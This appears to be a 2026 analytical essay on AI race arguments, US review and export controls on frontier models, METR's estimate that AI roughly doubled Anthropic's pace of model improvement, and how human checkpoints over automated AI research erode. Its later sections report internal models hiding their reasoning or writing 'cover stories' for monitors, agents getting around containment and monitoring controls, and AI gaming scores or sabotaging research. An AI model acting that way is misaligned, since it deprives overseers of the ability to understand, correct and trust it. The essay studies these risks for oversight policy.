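They also think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too many things going right. The US would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack from China, and then persuade or force a nuclear power to accept its terms. The US would then have to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. And an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator take power in the US.

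The danger of war is the least certain part of Rendall and colleagues' case, as they partly acknowledge. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving explosively. A race could also raise the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, turns into a war.

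Their most disputed claim is that China isn't racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they cite researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people in the US have created almost all of the race narrative. The US hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell fairly advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

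But a government that was racing would have good reasons to hide it, so this evidence is fairly weak. Even without racing, China could overtake a country that had stopped, because Chinese companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep improving their models. So Bessent may be right that China wouldn't pause, even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that it isn't racing. The difference matters because an American sprint could turn ordinary competition into a race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI*.

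Refusing to race doesn't remove the danger if someone else carries on. Rendall and colleagues accept that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If American companies would otherwise be the first to build a dangerous system, American restraint alone could delay its arrival by up to the length of their lead, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. That delay could be valuable if people used it for safety research, but a longer one would require China to hold back as well.

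Rendall and colleagues also want the US to share what it learns about alignment, even without an agreement. The US shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A possible objection is that a small improvement in safety might persuade a cautious rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, an effect known as risk compensation. This objection would not apply to a method that made AI reliably safe.

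### What made the US hold models back

On his first day in office, Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. By May 2026, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models because they had become so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026) reports that Bessent became more active in AI policy after financial institutions warned that such models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems.

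Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models.

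A May draft of the executive order had allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that the administration withdrew the longer version over concerns about competition with China. If so, the argument against pausing affected even a voluntary review. But a review before release takes up little of a company's research lead, so revenue and foreign customers are better reasons to worry about a long one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

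Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed legally binding export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had claimed that it could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, and an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

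The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to cut off all its customers to comply. According to Anthropic, the government had shown it only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

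The government had not published the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified a 2018 export control law as its most likely basis and called its breadth unprecedented. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it came after release and wasn't based on any agreed threshold. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

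The government may have had other motives, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ball also pointed out that the administration, which favoured selling advanced chips to China, had just cut Britain off from America's best models. But officials soon restrained one of Anthropic's rivals too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This makes it less likely that the government acted only out of hostility to Anthropic, though OpenAI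 had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials were choosing who got early access to new models. The White House denied that it approved releases. It finished the framework for voluntary review in early August but kept it secret. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the framework asks makers of closed models with the strongest hacking skills to submit them for testing before release, and exempts American models that anyone can download. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. The framework was still unpublished by October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models it covered.

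Governments sometimes hold AI development back as well as pushing it forward. The US delayed models that threatened systems officials had to protect. The delays lasted only weeks, and the US did not wait for China to do the same.

### Do these measures reach internal deployment?

The executive order doesn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to help build its successor. The 30 days end at the planned release to partners, so staff can use the model before and during the review. A developer may ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, but it doesn't need permission to continue. The August framework, as Ramkumar describes it, also applies before release. Neither would necessarily have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models that carried it out.

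The June export controls came closer, but only because of their wording about nationality. They stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they worked on capabilities or safety. As Anthropic described them, the controls didn't stop American employees from using the same models for research. If the controls slowed AI development at Anthropic, that was a side effect of a rule about hacking.

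China may be moving towards broader rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. Such standards could in principle cover training and internal use, depending on how regulators write and enforce them. Also in November, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay isn't policy, but it suggests that concern about losing control has reached official circles in China. By contrast, the guardrails that American and Chinese officials discussed in May were meant to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models.

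Governments may have concentrated on release because that is when banks and hospitals face a new danger from outsiders. Checks on release are also easier to reconcile with the fear of China, since research can continue while the public waits. A check that blocked internal deployment would slow research and reduce the lead, so Bessent's argument is strongest against pauses that would interrupt recursive self-improvement.

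## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

AI systems write most of Anthropic's code, and they have probably helped the company improve its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR called its access to the company's data unprecedented, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

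### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that the team neither asked for nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models. But METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, which is when even a model the company never released could start helping to build its successors.

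METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| **Main analysis of AECI scores** | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **Other ways of analysing the scores** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
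| **Models from all developers included** | 1.4 times |
| **METR's overall judgment** | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of gains in one year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores are therefore consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to a near-tripling.

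METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including their models could hide part of a real acceleration.

The overall judgment of about two also draws on evidence METR couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It applies only to tasks with clear goals and results that a program can check. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

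### How far to trust a redacted report

METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a list of what most speeds up research would be useful to a rival, but it also means that competition limits what the public can learn about the pace of AI development.

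METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and kept control of its conclusions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising redactions. That would be a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but METR's findings were not lenient. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

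Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Without that check, outsiders can't tell whether safety research is getting its share of the extra speed.

### How METR separated AI's contribution from computing power

A company can improve its models faster by training them with more compute, hiring more researchers, finding a better training method or getting more help from AI. Of these, METR could check compute directly. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR is confident that compute wasn't the cause.

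METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's employees disagreed about this, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. METR concluded that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It said it had no decisive evidence on this point, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

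Tadepalli puts AI's share below half by counting the chips that researchers use for experiments as well as those used for training. But if Anthropic added the experiment chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an important cause of the speed-up. Even then, a limit on research compute could slow progress more than the 80% figure suggests.

After METR's report came out, a pseudonymous blogger suggested a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for this, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

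This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is also consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can use compute better without adding more. If nostalgebraist is right, progress should continue at its new speed, whereas it should keep getting faster if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. A steady pace wouldn't fully settle the question, however, because AI's growing help might only make up for discoveries getting harder.

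The release of Mythos Preview could also have caused a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone are consistent with this view, but that the stronger unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, the current pace is somewhat slower than METR's estimate, because the jump wouldn't repeat.

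### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in two steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Companies improve models by using more training compute and by finding better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If training compute supplied only a third of the progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

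The second step converts the speed-up in algorithms into research labour. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, and the supply of chips is no greater than it would have been anyway, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for AI causing only part of the acceleration and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

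In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra thinks the two figures match surprisingly well. But people voted with emoji, and METR gave the polls little weight. If Anthropic added research compute faster than before, its researchers also needed less help from AI to double the pace. In a more careful poll of 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as fast. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

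### When did Anthropic reach its threshold?

Under Anthropic's policy, the company would reach the threshold for automated AI research if AI doubled the pace of progress, or if the company expected it to. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa describes the unpublished version as less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

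METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, even though it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

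In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports a few days later. Zinner reported that Anthropic then determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement may partly be about the baseline. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the speed-up look too large. But AI was already helping with code by 2025, which would make the speed-up look too small.

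The public learned very late how close the July models were. METR's report came almost four months after 15 July. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's own data, published in June 2026, give a better idea of what the models do. The claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code covers only lines that reached the company's products and systems. With scripts and experimental code included, Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools, so people type even less of the code than these figures suggest, but writing code is only part of building a model.

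Claude also finishes more of its assignments without help. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges whether each session went well, so these rates may be too high. In one case, an upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and some text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

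Anthropic also gives every new model the same optimisation test. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the code was to begin with, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from their own training code. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models with each other and with people than for estimating how much Claude could speed up real training.

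Agents also had a clear target in the study where they designed every experiment, which tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They had to close the gap between a strong model's performance with a weak supervisor and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. A problem that can be scored throughout is also close to ideal for AI agents, because they can see at once whether an idea has worked.

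Most research decisions don't come with a score. To test how well Claude models choose the next step, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for instance while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored the model 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

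It is much easier to improve on people's decisions when they are making a mistake. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both sets are representative, a model that scores 64% on the mistakes and 20% on the good choices would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than about 68% of such moments. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone because both models faced the same decisions. It could mean, as Anthropic interprets it, that research judgment is another skill that models will gradually learn.

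### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

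OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It calculates this ratio by comparing the agents' total effort with the people's total labour, counting eight hours of human labour as a workday. In June, the agents' total was still lower than the people's, so the ratio more than tripled in about two months.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday as three days of research output for each human day, but the ratio measures effort, not output. If an agent-workday means eight hours of an agent running, a researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each would reach 3.1, even if everything they produced was useless. The ratio would also rise if agents ran longer because they were stuck.

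AI use varies widely between researchers. The median researcher using agents consumed more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users may therefore account for much of the agents' work, and use could grow a lot if their colleagues copy them.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. More agents and more compute probably both contributed, but OpenAI's figures don't separate their effects. Some teams stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle many of those problems.

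### What people still decide

At both companies, AI does much of the work of carrying out an idea, and people mostly decide which ideas are worth carrying out. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests roughly this division:

| Part of the work | What AI systems do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing research** | Suggest ideas and next steps | Which problems matter |
| **Running experiments** | Write the code, run it, find faults and try variations | What counts as success, which results to trust and when to give up |
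| **Engineering** | Write most of the code and check proposed changes | What to build and whether to accept important changes |
| **Training a frontier model** | Help with parts of the process | The overall plan and whether to continue |
| **Using or releasing a model** | Run tests and summarise the results | Whether the model is safe enough |

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that this could change soon. OpenAI says people still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system.

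Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the total work. As AI takes over the rest, people spend more of their time setting direction, and each researcher directs far more work than before. They may also know less about the work they direct. One employee told the company that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Is full recursive self-improvement near?

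Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to do everything in the table, including making the decisions people still make. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its June essay, but he based this estimate on public information and calls it a "reluctant view". Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's report could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

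One of METR's findings supports these forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check whether METR overlooked one. METR's estimate was higher than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

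Some sceptics doubt the companies' motives. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote in June that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic had published its essay days after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in it but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The companies' interests are a good reason to be careful with their numbers, but they don't explain why METR reached a similar conclusion.

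Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that AI writing more code shows it is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap". This was a reasonable objection to Anthropic's June data, since lines of code are a poor measure of progress. It applies less to METR's later estimate, which concerns how fast the models themselves improve.

The sceptics' best evidence is about reliability. METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates based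 on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's reconstruction of the benchmark trend predicts a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of early September. His ratios imply a time horizon of only about 12 minutes in real work at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

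Naam considers several objections. Some real tasks may be impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. Anthropic's models may also be well ahead, but Naam couldn't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, which he considers irresponsible. And a time horizon at 80% success is a poor measure of the best an agent can do, since OpenAI's models can sometimes complete several days' worth of work.

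METR and Naam could both be right. An agent that often fails can still speed up research a great deal when retrying takes little time or money and a researcher throws away the failures. Once nobody is checking, those failures end up in the next model. So progress could have doubled despite the unreliability Naam describes. That unreliability is a much more serious obstacle to removing people completely, though a company might try anyway.

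The models' weak judgment also suggests that they still need human direction. They rarely improve on a researcher who is doing well, and someone has to recognise a bad research direction before it wastes months of compute. Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company therefore thinks research will keep accelerating even if AI never learns good judgment. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for a future in which a few people direct a huge amount of automated work than for one in which AI needs no direction.

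There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, in which AI capabilities grow towards infinity by some fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can't happen unless the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build falls rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes 24 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations can fit into 48 weeks. But if every generation takes at least two weeks, because the chips need that long or because people insist on testing the model, there can be only 26 a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, since each generation might bring a larger improvement than the one before.

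## How do human checkpoints disappear, and what is lost with them?

A company can lose its human checkpoints without deciding to abolish them, by handing the checking to AI piece by piece. It usually does this because people have become the slowest part of the process, and each change may be sensible on its own. Several of these changes have already happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. The end point, where people approve work that none of them understands, is still mostly conjecture.

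### AI reviews code that AI wrote

This has already happened at Anthropic. When the company checked past incidents on its chat service, it found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. People had missed all of those bugs, so this is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer but much weaker evidence for removing the human reviewer.

Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 70. Adding an AI reviewer that finds 10 of the other 30 cuts the number missed to 20. If the company then drops the human reviewers, it misses those 20 plus any of the 70 that the AI overlooks. If the AI overlooks more than 10 of those 70, the company misses more bugs than it did with human reviewers alone.

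Anthropic's check can't settle this, because it covered only bugs that people had missed. The company also describes those bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude finds faults in code it wrote itself, where the writer and the reviewer may miss the same faults.

Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Once the two are equal, the company expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and there is a lot to review. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, overseen by an engineer who thought the work would have taken a person four years. Even if the engineer had spent all of that month's 20 or so working days reading the fixes, that would have allowed only about 12 minutes for each. The errors became a thousand times rarer, so the fixes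 seem to have worked, but an engineer with that much to review probably relies more on results than on reading the code.

The OpenAI team that built an internal product with Codex went further and made human review optional.

### Agents choose and run experiments

This has happened on at least one small problem, in Anthropic's study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, though people still chose the problem. Chan and colleagues also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

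By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to let AI choose the problems as well. In a September essay quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expected the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". He also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but puts self-improvement and automated alignment research first. Mowshowitz would prefer the opposite and blames competitive pressure for OpenAI's choice.

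A researcher who approves each experiment also knows how many ideas failed. If 20 useless ideas each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A researcher who tried all 20 would know to distrust that result, but one who received only the best result from an agent wouldn't know about the failures without reading the logs.

### New models start work before their tests end

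This has been normal practice at Anthropic, although the company has recently become more cautious. Even with the 24-hour gate, staff used Mythos Preview while fuller testing continued.

If a test finds a serious fault in the model after the company has started using it for research, the company has to fix the model, identify the code, data and experimental results the model produced in the meantime, and decide whether to trust them.

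### AI grades the tests

AI already does much of the marking. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with people's, for example, another Claude was the judge. It usually picked the researchers' decisions when they had chosen well, so it doesn't simply favour AI. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the judge gets close cases right.

When a company uses one model to grade another, an older grader may not understand what a newer model is doing, and an equally capable grader may have the same faults. People can check a sample of the grades, and for the past few years they could also read the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. Pachocki also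 thinks this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective. In 2026, AI agents at several companies got around controls meant to contain or monitor them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) and the companies' reports.

### The signature that remains

People at both companies still decide whether to use or release a model, but their approval could become a formality. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which a person understands the research and uses that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors and sending work back. By this definition, a manager who can refuse permission but can't follow the argument for granting it isn't providing oversight, even though they still have authority.

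Nobody has shown that a company has reached this point with a frontier model. But people can judge too late even with extensive data, as METR's review suggests Anthropic may have done with its threshold for automated research.

Some oversight was informal. One Anthropic employee said work used to depend on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running. Claude is faster, the employee said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Those favours also let colleagues see each other's work and notice when something looked odd.

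### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues analyse the oversight gap by separating how much oversight the research needs, how much a company can provide, and how much it actually provides.

Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of checking a week, and its reviewers have 80 hours available but spend only 60. Of the 40-hour gap, the team couldn't have covered 20 hours and chose not to cover the other 20. If AI doubles the amount of work and nothing else changes, the gap grows to 140 hours. Hours are a crude measure, since a reviewer who doesn't understand the work could spend all week on it and find nothing.

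AI can increase the need for oversight simply by producing more code, experiments and decisions. It may also make more errors than people, or learn to get a high score without doing the task properly. As progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because approving the next model could mean approving a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

A company may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. Those who remain may stop writing code and running experiments themselves, and so lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. AI's results may also become harder to understand, for instance if they use new mathematics, and people in a hurry check less carefully.

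Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. These five bear most directly on the gap:

| What to measure | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **How often checks catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research** | How good the oversight could be | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| **Time researchers spend checking** | How much oversight happens | Tracking staff raises privacy concerns, and time isn't understanding |
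| **Share of AI's work with defects, at each level of review** | The size of the gap | Takes the most effort to collect |
| **Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour** | How much oversight the work needs | Misses the attempts nobody detects |
| **Actions AI may take without approval** | Where no human checkpoint exists | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Anthropic could answer the question its bug test leaves open by comparing how many defects later appear in code reviewed by people, by AI and by both. Counts of sabotage attempts are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that models have become less trustworthy or that monitoring has improved.

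Companies could start with the lists of what AI may do without approval, which are fairly easy to compile. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

### AI may be the better overseer

Human review may not deserve to be the standard used here. People get tired, skim long changes and approve their friends' work. An AI reviewer can read the eight-hundredth fix as carefully as the first, and it can watch every action an agent takes. Watching human employees that closely would be impractical, and they would hate it. Chan and colleagues accept that automated tools could oversee AI research more effectively or more cheaply than people, and that more capable AI might make fewer mistakes in the first place.

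They also draw an analogy with programming languages. Few programmers today write the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Most write in a more convenient language, which a program called a compiler translates into those instructions. This lets them build far more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. On this view, researchers could stop reading most AI-written code and lose very little.

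The compiler analogy works for ordinary mistakes but is less convincing for deception, because a compiler follows fixed rules, while training could reward an AI for looking correct when it isn't. A company can plant bugs to test whether an AI reviewer finds them. It is much harder to test whether the reviewer would report a fault it has itself, or one that a more capable model had disguised.

Shared blind spots also limit how much a second AI reviewer adds. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of serious faults let through 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Human reviewers share blind spots too, especially if they trained together, but a person and an AI probably share fewer than two copies of Claude do. This is a reason to keep some human review even if AI reviewers are better on average. It doesn't justify having a person approve every routine change, and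 automating those approvals could give human reviewers more time for the most important decisions.

### Keeping a model inside the company

If a model seems too dangerous to release, the obvious precaution is to keep it inside the company. Mills reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the control problems, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

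Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, and the company can shut it down without cutting off customers. But the loop of AI helping to build better AI runs inside the company, so a model can take part in it without being released. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic already has a model like this. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that the company's staff used heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data, but that Anthropic had no plans to release. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and the model was a smaller improvement than Mythos was over Opus 4.6. But a company could also use a much stronger model internally without releasing it.

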